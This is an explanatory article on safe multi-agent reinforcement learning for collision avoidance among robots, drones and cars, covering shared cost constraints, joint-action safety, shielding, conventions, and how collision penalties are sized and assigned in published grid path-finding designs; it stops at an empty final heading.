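# Collision avoidance in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: shared constraints, joint actions and blame

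## Learning agents that share a space

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones or cars, simulated or real, and they can collide. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how such agents can learn a task while keeping collisions and other harmful events rare, or ruling them out. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it a young research area and consider the single-agent version relatively well studied. Most of the vocabulary comes from the single-agent version, so it is easiest to begin with one robot.

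### One robot on a grid

A warehouse floor can be modelled as a grid of squares, some of which hold shelves. A robot has to carry a bin to a packing station. At each time step it can wait or move to one of the four neighbouring squares, which gives it five actions. The state is everything about the floor that affects what happens next, including the robot's square and the locations of the shelves and the station. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, from what it observes. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The simplest scheme gives 1 for reaching the station and 0 for every other step.

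Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. If the robot first stands aside for two steps, the same reward adds only about 0.28. Waiting therefore lowers the return even when the designer set no penalty for it, which matters when the robot has to give way to other agents.

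The robot starts with a poor policy, often a random one. It acts and collects rewards, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. The robot also has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise it would never find the shorter aisle. Exploration makes safety difficult because a robot that learns purely by trial and error has to hit shelves before it learns to avoid them.

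### A second robot

When a second robot with its own bin is added to the floor, both robots choose their actions at the same moment, and how the floor changes depends on both choices. The joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one time step. If both robots enter the same free square at a crossing, they collide, although either move would have been harmless alone.

The standard model for this situation is the Markov game. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it under its other common name, the stochastic game, as a list of five things:

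$$\langle N, S, A, P, r \rangle$$

$N$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states. $A$ is the set of joint actions, each with one action per agent. $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the joint action, and $r$ gives each agent its reward. "Markov" means that predicting what comes next requires only the current state, not the earlier history. With a single agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, which the lone robot was solving.

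Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such robots have almost ten million. If one computer could see the entire floor and command every robot, controlling them would still, in principle, be a single-agent problem with a very large set of actions.

Real robots rarely have that view. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for path finding on grids, gives each agent a square window centred on itself. The window shows the obstacles and other agents inside it and the direction of the agent's own goal, but not where the other agents are going. An agent with memory can infer some of this by comparing two consecutive windows to see which way a neighbour moved. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) accordingly defines a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A policy that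 uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

A Markov game in which agents have only such partial views is called a partially observable stochastic game. If all the agents also share one reward, it is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Partial views make optimal solutions much harder to compute. Amato explains that solving an ordinary Markov decision process optimally takes time polynomial in the size of the model, while solving a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Learning methods therefore produce approximate solutions.

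Most of these methods also give each agent its own policy. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams under a common safety limit, represents the team's behaviour as a product of policies, one per agent, each acting on that agent's observation. These policies are independent, meaning that the agents make their random choices separately, with no shared random signal to coordinate them.

Rewards determine how far the agents' interests align. In a cooperative game, the agents have compatible goals and often receive the same reward. POGEMA, for example, offers a shared reward equal to the fraction of agents that reach a goal at that step. In a competitive game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed games lie between the two. In road traffic, for example, drivers have different destinations, but they all want to avoid a crash. The possibility of collision tends to make competitive tasks more like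 mixed games. Two racing drones compete to finish first, but a mid-air collision can put both out of the race.

### Reward and cost

The quickest way for a designer to stop the two robots from colliding is to take points off when they do. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small grid example. An agent earns 10 when it first reaches its target. On each step before that, it loses 1 plus its distance from the target, and it loses a further fixed amount if it shares a square with another agent anywhere except at the target.

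A penalty that deducts reward for a crash combines trip length and safety in one number. A return of −40 may come from a long, careful trip or a short one with a crash, and the return alone doesn't show which.

The alternative is to record violations in a second number, the cost, and use the reward only to measure performance on the task. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a 2019 set of simulated control tasks that became a standard testbed, the agent should maximise a reward function while keeping separate cost functions within bounds. The designer still has to decide what the cost measures. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, includes one cost that switches on when the agent hits a solid obstacle, regardless of how hard it hits, and another that grows as the agent pushes deeper into a hazardous region.

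Keeping cost separate from reward makes bookkeeping easier. More importantly, it spares the designer from having to guess, before training starts, how heavily a penalty should weigh collisions against delivery time. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robot-control models, makes the usual objection that the outcome is sensitive to this hand-picked weight and that training can keep favouring a high-reward run that breaks the safety budget. With a separate cost, the designer can state a requirement such as one collision per thousand deliveries directly as a cost limit, which is the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur.

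The two approaches differ less than this suggests. Kushwaha and colleagues show that once the weight on the constraint is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reward problem with a penalty. Constrained methods differ mostly in how they find this weight, which many adjust during training until the limit holds.

With several agents, a cost can belong to one agent or to the whole team. In the constrained Markov game that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, each agent can have its own cost functions, and a limit on one agent's cost is an individual constraint. *SafeDiSTL* uses a shared constraint, in which the team has a single cost that depends on the state and the joint action, and a single budget per episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Shared constraints suit collisions because whether two robots have collided depends on both their positions.

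### How strict, and from when

Researchers use the word "safe" for requirements of very different strength. For example, a requirement may limit the expected number of collisions per episode to 0.1. A policy that collides once in every ten episodes meets this limit, as does one that collides ten times in one episode out of every hundred and never in the other ninety-nine.

A ban on violations is much stricter than a limit on accumulated cost, because no step of any episode may break the rule. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from everything around it at every moment. They note that such rules are much harder to learn than cost limits, and that in practice many systems enforce them with an outside mechanism that corrects the agent's actions. A third kind of constraint caps the probability of failure. If the first collision ends the episode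 and has a cost of 1, the expected cost is essentially the probability of a collision, so methods for cost limits can handle this case too.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which deals with cars, rejects relying on reward alone because it offers no formal guarantee against catastrophe. That criticism is fair, but a constrained method's limit on average cost does not by itself guarantee anything about the next episode either.

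A policy that is safe after training can still have caused thousands of collisions during it, so the timing of a safety constraint matters as much as its strictness. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed that most training took place in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, but they expected it to move into the real world, where a robot must not injure people while it explores. Most of the theory covers only the finished policy. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that keeping every intermediate policy safe as well typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from.

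### Training together, acting apart

When two robots learn in the same space, each is part of the other's environment, so each robot's environment changes as the other learns. A moving obstacle that doesn't learn would not cause this problem. Suppose the first robot has learned that the middle aisle is usually free because the second robot has been going round the outside. If the second robot then learns to use the middle aisle, the same move from the same square can have a different result even though the floor hasn't changed, and what the first robot learned is no longer accurate.

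When agents learn in a shared space, each agent's environment changes as the others adapt. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Huh and Mohapatra stress that it breaks a basic assumption of single-agent algorithms, and that an algorithm cannot simply average out the changes as noise because they come from another learner's structured adaptation. It also affects safety measurements, because a collision rate measured against one version of a partner may not hold for the next.

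A common partial remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information about any agent. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. This suits the way people build these systems. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that training typically happens in a simulator, where all positions and actions are available, while the agents later act without that central information. Amato calls this the most common approach in the field. Controlling the agents centrally after training as well would require fast and reliable communication, and training them entirely separately would give up the extra information.

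Often the central information enters through a critic, a learned estimate of future reward or cost. The critic works alongside the policies during training. In one basic version, which Amato sets out for a team with a shared reward, each step goes as follows:

1. Every agent picks an action from its own history, and the environment returns the team's reward and the new observations.
2. The critic, which has access to all the agents' histories, estimates the return from the new situation. The algorithm adds the reward just received and compares the total with the critic's estimate from before the step.
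3. The difference corrects the critic. It also adjusts each agent's policy, making the action just taken more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse.

Safe versions often train a second critic in the same way on cost.

A critic that takes the joint action as an input partly addresses non-stationarity, because the probability of each next state, given the current state and every agent's action, stays the same as the agents learn. But the return also depends on the agents' later actions, so the critic's estimates must still be updated as their policies change. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in both theory and experiments that a centralised critic is not strictly better than decentralised ones.

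The scheme causes two problems for collision avoidance. The first is credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to the outcome. In the version above, the same difference adjusts every agent's policy, so a robot that waited sensibly gets the same correction as the robot that drove into it. The second problem arises after training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that critics may use central information because the agents do not need them once training is over. What the critic learned about dangerous joint actions then remains only to the extent that it shaped the separate policies, and nothing in the scheme itself checks a joint action before the robots carry it out.

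### The tasks

Four kinds of task recur in experiments on learned collision avoidance.

In grid path finding, each agent must reach its goal square quickly without hitting obstacles or other agents. The main application is automated warehouses, where robots move in synchronised steps. In the POGEMA simulator, when two agents try to enter the same square, the default rule cancels their moves and both stay where they were. These conflicts therefore appear in the results as lost time rather than as collisions.

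In continuous navigation, agents steer through open space, and their positions and speeds vary smoothly. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes the goal-reaching tasks of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In these tasks, the agent earns reward for moving towards the goal and incurs cost for violations such as touching a hazard.

In highway merging, a car on a slip road has to join a lane of traffic whose drivers may or may not make room. It matters whether the other cars are learning too. Kushwaha and colleagues list Highway-env, which includes a merging task, as a single-agent simulator, and SMARTS as one that supports several agents.

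Drone racing is the fastest of the four. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) flew up to four small quadrotors at once round a 75-metre circuit with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Each autonomous drone receives its own state and the relative position and velocity of every competitor, so limited sight is less of a problem than in the warehouse. The main difficulty is sharing the air, because the drones compete for the same line through narrow gates and the downwash from one disturbs the flight of its neighbours. In a two-drone race, the danger of a collision nearly disappears once the autonomous drone has pulled ahead. The danger persists with more drones, and Geles and colleagues report that drones using strategies tuned for solo flight or duels collide more and finish less often as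 the field grows.

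## Why safety depends on the joint action

Two robots approach a crossing, one from the west and one from the south. Between them is a single free square that both have to pass through, and each robot chooses Go or Wait. If one goes while the other waits, it gets across. If both wait, nothing happens, and if both go, they collide. The example is invented and much smaller than any real task, but it contains the main difficulty. The safe joint actions are

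$$\{(\text{Go},\text{Wait}),\ (\text{Wait},\text{Go}),\ (\text{Wait},\text{Wait})\}$$

with the western robot's action written first.

Turning this set into a separate list of permitted actions for each robot would let each choose without consulting the other. This works for shelves, because a robot can check on its own whether a move would hit one. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes avoiding obstacles as a local safety property and avoiding collisions between robots as a global one, which depends on the joint state.

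Separate lists of allowed actions fail at the crossing. If both lists include Go, both robots can choose it at once, so Go must be removed from at least one list, and a robot without Go can never cross. Counting also shows that separate lists can't match the safe set, which has three joint actions. Two lists allow every combination of their entries, so with two actions per robot they allow one, two or four joint actions.

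*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent keeps only the actions that are safe whatever its teammate does, both are left with 0. The team then loses its best joint action, in which the first agent plays 1 and the second plays 0. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agents carry them out, and splitting it into one part per agent causes the same loss.

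Costs resist splitting too. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a team's cost is sometimes just the sum of costs that depend on one agent's action each, but that collision avoidance is inherently about joint configurations. The crossing gives a short proof. Suppose that two individual costs, $c_1$ and $c_2$, add up to 1 when both robots go and to 0 otherwise. Then

$$[c_1(\text{Go})+c_2(\text{Go})]+[c_1(\text{Wait})+c_2(\text{Wait})]=1+0$$

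$$[c_1(\text{Go})+c_2(\text{Wait})]+[c_1(\text{Wait})+c_2(\text{Go})]=0+0$$

The left-hand sides contain the same four terms, so they cannot equal both 1 and 0. No such pair of costs exists.

### Separate coins and a shared coin

The separate lists still allow collisions if the robots choose at random. If each robot tosses its own fair coin and goes on heads, both go 25% of the time. More generally, if the robots go independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they collide with probability $pq$, which is zero only if one of them never goes.

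Making both robots more hesitant lowers the risk but costs time. Suppose each goes with probability $p$ at every step until at least one of them moves. The chance that this first move is a collision is

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

With $p=0.5$, that is one in three. With $p=0.1$, it falls to about 5%, but the robots wait at the crossing for about five steps on average before anything happens.

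If both robots can see the result of the same coin toss, they can each get the crossing half the time and never collide. On heads the western robot goes and the southern one waits, and on tails they do the reverse. Roth (2017), in *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, analyses the same situation with two drivers. A driver who goes alone gains 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each loses 100. When the drivers randomise separately, the only equilibrium in which both sometimes go has each of them stopping with probability 100/101. They crash about once in ten thousand encounters, and both stop 98% of the time. Each driver's average payoff is zero, the same as never going. No pair of independent policies produces the fair outcome in which each driver goes alone half the time, but a traffic light does, and a driver who expects the other to obey the light does best by obeying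 it too.

The shared signal can also be deterministic. If two robots have synchronised clocks, the western one could go on even steps and the southern one on odd steps. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an extreme example with two grid agents that see nothing of their surroundings. Because their observation never changes, no rule based on the current observation alone can keep them apart, but a schedule that tracks the steps brings both to their targets without a collision.

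Without such a signal, independent policies that mix the two good outcomes also produce the bad one some of the time. For the same reason, a method that penalizes collisions can have a duality gap, which is the amount by which the result of independent policies falls short of the value calculated with the best penalty.

### Three meanings of a safe action

Whether Go is safe for the western robot depends on what one assumes about the southern robot. Researchers make at least three different assumptions, but often use the same word, "safe", whichever one they make.

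The strictest assumption is that an action is safe only if it avoids a collision whatever the other agents do. At the crossing, only Wait meets this condition. Applying it requires knowing what the other robot is physically able to do, but not what it intends. Sometimes, however, no action qualifies. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it, and show that a car on an ordinary road cannot achieve this. A car with others on all sides can neither stop them from driving into it nor get away.

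Under a more permissive definition, an action is safe if its risk is acceptable given the other agents' current policies. If the southern robot currently waits 99% of the time, Go carries a 1% risk of collision, which a designer may accept. But the designer has to know the southern robot's policy, and the risk changes as that robot learns. If it later waits only 60% of the time, the risk rises to 40%.

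The problem gets worse when both robots learn at once. Suppose both have become so cautious that they always wait. From its experience, each then estimates that Go would be safe and earn more reward. Both estimates are correct when the algorithm makes them, but if both robots switch to Go in the same update, they collide at the next step. Kushwaha and colleagues reproduce a bound on how much one agent's cost can rise after an update. The bound includes a term for how far every agent's policy has moved, so an agent can exceed its own cost limit even if its policy has not changed.

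In the remaining sense, an action is safe as long as everyone follows a convention, such as obeying the light or giving way to the right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a detailed convention for cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) tests and formally verifies it, and summarises the rule as follows. Two cars should keep a safe distance that depends on their speeds. While they do, each may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Once the distance is too short, they must make a prescribed evasive response within a set reaction time. The rule is meant to ensure that a car following it never causes an accident, and that there are no accidents if everyone follows it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the car to be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

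Conventions let agents safely take actions that worst-case reasoning rules out. In the example from Adalat and colleagues, the first agent can safely choose 1 if the second commits to always choosing 0. A convention can also divide the work of avoiding a collision, so that each agent has an avoidance share instead of one agent doing it all. But a convention fails when somebody breaks it, for example because a sensor is faulty or a driver runs a red light. It can fail even among robots that all behave consistently. If one fleet has learned to give way to the right and another to the left, each works well alone, but when robots from the two fleets meet at a crossing, both may go or both may wait.

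A convention seems the most useful of the three for a designer who controls every robot, because software can then enforce the commitments, but nobody has that control on a public road.

### Collisions on a grid

On a grid it seems obvious what a collision is, but papers differ. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out the common definitions. Let $\pi_i[x]$ be the square that robot $i$ occupies after $x$ steps. Robots $i$ and $j$ have a same-cell conflict, which Stern and colleagues call a vertex conflict, if

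$$\pi_i[x]=\pi_j[x]$$

They have a swap conflict if they trade places in one step:

$$\pi_i[x+1]=\pi_j[x]\quad\text{and}\quad \pi_j[x+1]=\pi_i[x]$$

A program that only checks whether two robots are in the same square will miss a swap, where two robots trade squares, because they are in different squares both before and after the step. In a narrow aisle, physical robots would meet head-on during the step. To detect swaps, the program has to compare both robots' moves as well as their final squares.

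Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) count both same-cell conflicts and swaps as collisions in *Where Paths Collide*, their survey of path finding for several agents. Yang and Yoshida count only same-cell conflicts. Even under this narrower definition, when their agents chose moves at random on a 4×4 grid with nine squares blocked, two agents collided in 72.7% of runs and three agents in 96.9%. Counting swaps could only have raised these figures, so collision rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

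Most search-based planners forbid swaps but allow following, in which one robot enters a cell just as another leaves it. Whether following is safe depends on what the robot in front does. If it stays put for one more step, the same move by the robot behind causes a same-cell conflict.

### Doomed before they touch

Grid robots can stop within a step, but real robots have momentum. A robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

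$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that take off 2 metres per second every second, that is 1 metre. Two such robots heading towards each other in an aisle too narrow for swerving need 2 metres between them. If the gap is 1.5 metres, they will collide even if both brake at once and as hard as they can. Contact comes half a second later, with each still moving at 1 metre per second. Until then they haven't touched, so a check for contact finds nothing wrong.

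*Inevitable collision states* names such situations and defines them as states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. LaValle (2020) shows in *The region of inevitable collision* that their region grows with the square of the speed. At 4 metres per second, the two robots would need 8 metres between them instead of 2. A racing drone at 22 metres per second would need about 12 metres to stop even if it braked at twice the acceleration of gravity.

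Whether a state is doomed depends only on one robot's options when the obstacle is a wall, but on both robots' options when there are two. At a gap of 3 metres, the robots in the aisle can stop with a metre to spare if both brake, but they collide if only one brakes and the other drives on. A robot that has to be safe whatever the other does would have to treat this state as doomed unless it could back out in time. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) found that, among many people or robots, the set of possibly doomed states is often so large that a robot using this rule stops and waits too often. The paper's alternative method estimates the probability of a collision from each state, allows for others reacting to the robot, and accepts some risk.

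Momentum also makes it harder for a learning algorithm to assign blame. In the aisle example, the cost occurs while both robots are braking as hard as they can, the best joint action still available. The mistake came at least half a second earlier, when they kept driving. At ten decisions a second, that is at least five steps before the crash, so the algorithm has to trace the cost back through those steps as well as divide it between the two robots.

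### Ten robots and 45 pairs

Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint actions, but the robots form only $10\times 9/2=45$ pairs. Same-cell and swap conflicts each involve two robots, so a joint action is free of them exactly when all 45 pairs are. A program can therefore check any proposed joint action by checking each pair, without listing the other joint actions.

As robots are added, the number of joint actions grows much faster than the number of pairs. Wang and colleagues analysed the experiments in more than 200 papers and found that learning-based methods mostly ran with 10 to 100 agents. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, but if each robot has five possible actions, they have about 8 × 10^69 joint actions.

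Checking each pair of agents is enough to tell whether a given joint action causes a collision, but not whether a safe joint action exists. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) describes three aircraft in which the first can turn one way to avoid the second and the other way to avoid the third, but cannot do both at once. The paper's remedy is for the aircraft to assume a shared evasive manoeuvre, such as everyone turning right.

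Another remedy is to decide which vehicle avoids which. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) proves that if every pair among three vehicles starts out safe, all three can stay safe under a joint strategy that makes this assignment. In a scheme of this kind described by *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021), only one vehicle in a pair takes avoiding action, and no vehicle has to avoid more than one other. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each pair can have a vehicle assigned to it, but four vehicles form six pairs, so at least two pairs would have none.

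Small risks also add up across pairs. If each of the 45 pairs has a 0.1% chance of colliding during an episode, the chance of at least one collision in the team can be as high as 4.5%. The team could therefore exceed a 1% limit even though each pair's risk looked acceptable.

Some rules concern more than two robots. Four robots on a two-by-two block can all move one square clockwise at the same time. No two share a square or swap places, and each moves into the square the next one is leaving. Stern and colleagues call this a cycle conflict, and a planner that forbids it but still allows following has to check all four moves together. Another such rule, which Garg and colleagues include among the global safety properties, is that a team's radio network must stay connected. Three robots in a line can meet this requirement even if the two at the ends are out of each other's range, because the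 middle one relays their messages. Four robots that have split into two distant pairs violate it, although each robot still has a partner within range.

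## Collision penalties: how large, and who pays

If robot $i$ pays a fixed penalty $c$ for its own collisions, its reward at one step is

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{task}} - c\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{robot } i \text{ collides}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't. For a robot that maximises its return, $c$ works as a price, so the robot will risk a collision whenever the time it expects to save is worth more.

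### The price of a contested cell

Suppose a free cell lies on a robot's shortest route, and another robot may enter it at the same moment. Going round takes two extra steps at a cost of 0.3 each, so driving straight through saves 0.6. If the probability of a collision is $p$, driving through pays on average when

$$p\,c < 0.6$$

With a penalty of 2, the robot goes whenever $p$ is below 0.30. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is 0.12. On many grids, colliding robots stay where they were, so a robot that collides also loses its shortcut. The robot then goes only when $pc < 0.6(1-p)$, which lowers the threshold at a penalty of 2 from 0.30 to 0.23.

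The probability $p$ depends on the other robot, which faces the same choice. We keep to the simpler condition and assume that the two robots choose independently. In one equilibrium, each drives through 30% of the time, because at that rate driving through and going round are worth the same, and they collide in 9% of encounters. A penalty of 5 cuts the collision rate to 1.4%. In two other equilibria, one robot always drives through and the other always goes round. These have no collisions, but a penalty that is the same for both robots gives them no reason to settle on one of these equilibria rather than the other.

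### Prices on published grids

The figures of 0.3 and 2 come from *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018), an early system that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a central planner. *MAPPER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) set a penalty of 5 for a collision but only 0.1 for a move. Both designs are now mainly of historical interest. *Distributed Heuristic Multi-Agent Path Finding with Communication* (DHC, 2021) set the collision penalty at 0.5, and later papers copied it. *SIGMA* (2025) kept the DHC rewards to make comparisons fairer, and *PC2P* (2026) uses them too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) has no penalty for steps and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

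| Design | Move | Wait away from goal | Collision | Goal reward | Collision risk worth taking to save two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartoretti and colleagues, 2018 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2 | +20 when all are on their goals | below 0.30 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −5 | +30 | below 0.04 |
| *SIGMA*, 2025 | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.5 | +3 | below 0.30 |
| *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 on first arrival, +1 when all are on their goals | depends on discounting |
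| *PC2P*, 2026 | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.5 | +3 | below 0.30 |

The last column applies the condition above to each design's step penalty. A collision penalty of 0.5 gives the same threshold as PRIMAL's 2 because the step penalty is also four times smaller. MAPPER is much stricter than its collision penalty of 5 suggests. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the size of a collision penalty means little unless it is compared with the other rewards.

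PRIMAL and MAPPER both penalize waiting more than moving, to encourage exploration. Sartoretti and colleagues found that training converged poorly without this difference, but it also increases the penalty for giving way. If the robot at the contested cell would have to wait two steps instead of going round, driving through is worth 1.0 under PRIMAL's rewards, and the acceptable collision risk rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Under MAPPER's rewards, the acceptable risk rises from 0.04 to 0.20.

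Systems often combine the penalty with other ways of keeping robots apart. During training, Sartoretti and colleagues removed invalid moves, such as driving into a wall, from the robots' options, which they found more stable than penalising those moves. They used the penalty for the remaining conflicts, in which several robots chose the same cell. In *PC2P*, a robot in a conflict takes its second-highest-rated action instead. *PRIMAL3* (2026) describes shielding at execution time, which prevents collisions but does not by itself ensure progress.

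### What each collider ignores

If a collision carries a penalty of 2 for each robot, the total penalty is 4, but each robot's reward includes only its own 2. Suppose the risk of collision at the contested cell is 0.25. By going, a robot saves 0.6 and loses 0.5 on average, for a gain of 0.1. The other robot also loses 0.5 on average, so the pair is worse off by 0.4. Economists call this effect on the other robot an externality. If the first robot's reward included both penalties, it would go only when $4p<0.6$, where $p$ is the collision risk, so the risk would have to be below 0.15.

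Penalizing each robot 4 for its own collisions gives the same threshold. The designer can therefore correct this externality without a shared reward, as long as every collision involves two robots and harms them equally. Doubling the penalty is wrong if a sturdy robot hits one carrying a fragile load, or if the wreck closes an aisle that eight others need. It also does nothing about harm without contact, such as forcing another robot into a long detour. Some designs add a separate penalty for blocking.

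Even if every collider is penalized, the designer has to decide which agents count as colliders. In the deadlock paper, a robot that tries to enter an occupied cell loses 1 and the robot already there loses nothing, but if two robots try to enter the same free cell, both are penalized. A finer rule would penalize each agent according to its blame for the collision, which requires a way to measure blame. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler rule for simulated cars, in which each car loses 0.75 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching its destination. The episode continues after a crash, so a car can be penalized several times.

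The case for selfish agents is that their rewards are easier to learn from. In *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021) argue that a shared reward becomes noisier as the number of agents rises, because it also reflects what every other agent does. If the returns of 50 drones vary independently and equally, their sum has a standard deviation about seven times that of a single drone's return, which makes the effect of one drone's manoeuvre much harder to detect.

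Ourari and colleagues therefore penalise each drone only for its own close encounters. At every step, a drone's reward falls by 1 for each other drone within 7 metres, although they count a collision only below 1.5 metres. They tuned the larger radius to get reasonable behaviour with up to 50 drones. In a simulated delivery task with four drones, the learned policy collected an average of 15.25 packages, against 1.5 and 3 for two conventional avoidance methods. With 14 drones, it collected 4.14, against 0 and 0.25. Individual penalties were evidently good enough for a working swarm, but they weren't compared with a shared reward, so the results don't show that they are better.

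### Charging the whole team

Suppose every robot in a team of ten receives the team's average reward. A collision that penalizes two robots by 2 each lowers the average by 0.4, and a gain of 0.6 for one robot raises it by 0.06. Driving through the contested cell therefore raises the expected average reward when $0.4p<0.06$, where $p$ is the probability of a collision. This gives the correct threshold of 0.15, which is the same for any team size.

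This works only if the designer averages the time penalties as well. If the robots share the collision penalty but each keeps its own time savings, the robot at the contested cell gains 0.6 and bears only 0.4 of the penalty, so it would go even if a collision were certain.

A reward for the whole team can also express requirements that no single agent's score contains. In *One for All, All for One*, Barbano, Webber and colleagues (2026) combine several copies of a path generator trained on one agent at a time. Paths that each avoid the walls of a maze can still collide with one another, so the method trains a coordinating component on a reward for the whole plan. This component coordinated up to four agents in the maze. It has access to every agent's state while it generates the paths, which makes it easier to work out what caused a low score.

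Shared penalties are harder to interpret for agents with a narrow view. Sartoretti and colleagues point out that a penalty can be confusing when its source is out of sight. They briefly tried giving joint rewards to robots within the same field of view and saw no noticeable difference in behaviour, but they give no figures, so the trial is weak evidence against shared rewards in general.

### Counting the effect on neighbours

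Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, reply to the case for selfish rewards that agents trained this way become aggressive, block one another and collide. Their remedy, CoRS, keeps a separate reward for each robot but adds a term for what its action leaves its neighbours able to do:

$$\tilde r_i=(1-\alpha)\,r_i+\alpha\,B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average, over robot $i$'s neighbours, of the maximum immediate reward each could obtain given robot $i$'s action. Neighbours are the robots within two grid moves of robot $i$, the distance at which a conflict can arise in one step. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight on $B_i$, from 0, where the robot is selfish, to 1, where it ignores its own reward.

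Song and colleagues take the maximum to avoid noise. They first considered using the neighbours' actual rewards, but these also depend on the neighbours' own actions. On a 10×10 map with ten robots, taking the maximum gave a much lower training loss.

In their one-step example, a robot can move up or right, and either move earns it −0.070. If it goes right, its neighbour can still move towards its goal and earn −0.070. If it goes up, the neighbour can earn at most −0.075. With $\alpha=0.5$, the formula gives −0.070 for right and −0.0725 for up, so the robot prefers to go right, which leaves its neighbour's way clear.

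The formula does not count a neighbour's collision penalty against a robot if the neighbour could have avoided the collision. When one robot moves into the contested cell, the other's best option is to wait or turn away, with a penalty of 0.075. The maximum is therefore calculated as if the neighbour gives way, and it leaves out the 0.5 penalty the neighbour would receive in a crash. CoRS mostly corrects a different externality, the delay that one robot imposes on another.

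The experiments also measure delay more than safety. Song and colleagues added CoRS to DHC, tuned $\alpha$ to 0.1675 over several rounds, and ran 200 test cases in each setting. In the most crowded settings, the success rate rose by more than 20%. The average number of steps fell from 179.69 to 151.02 with 64 robots on a 40×40 map, and from 213.75 to 193.50 with 128 robots on an 80×80 map. As in POGEMA, robots whose moves conflict stay where they are, so a collision appears in the results only as lost time.

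Better cooperation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With only four robots on the 40×40 map, where they should rarely meet, the average fell from 64.15 steps to 50.36, a larger proportional saving than with 64 robots. Song and colleagues also slightly raised the reward for moving towards the goal and fine-tuned their policy over several rounds, and either change could have shortened the routes. The higher success rates in crowded settings are better evidence that counting the effect on neighbours helps.

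### Penalties for rare accidents

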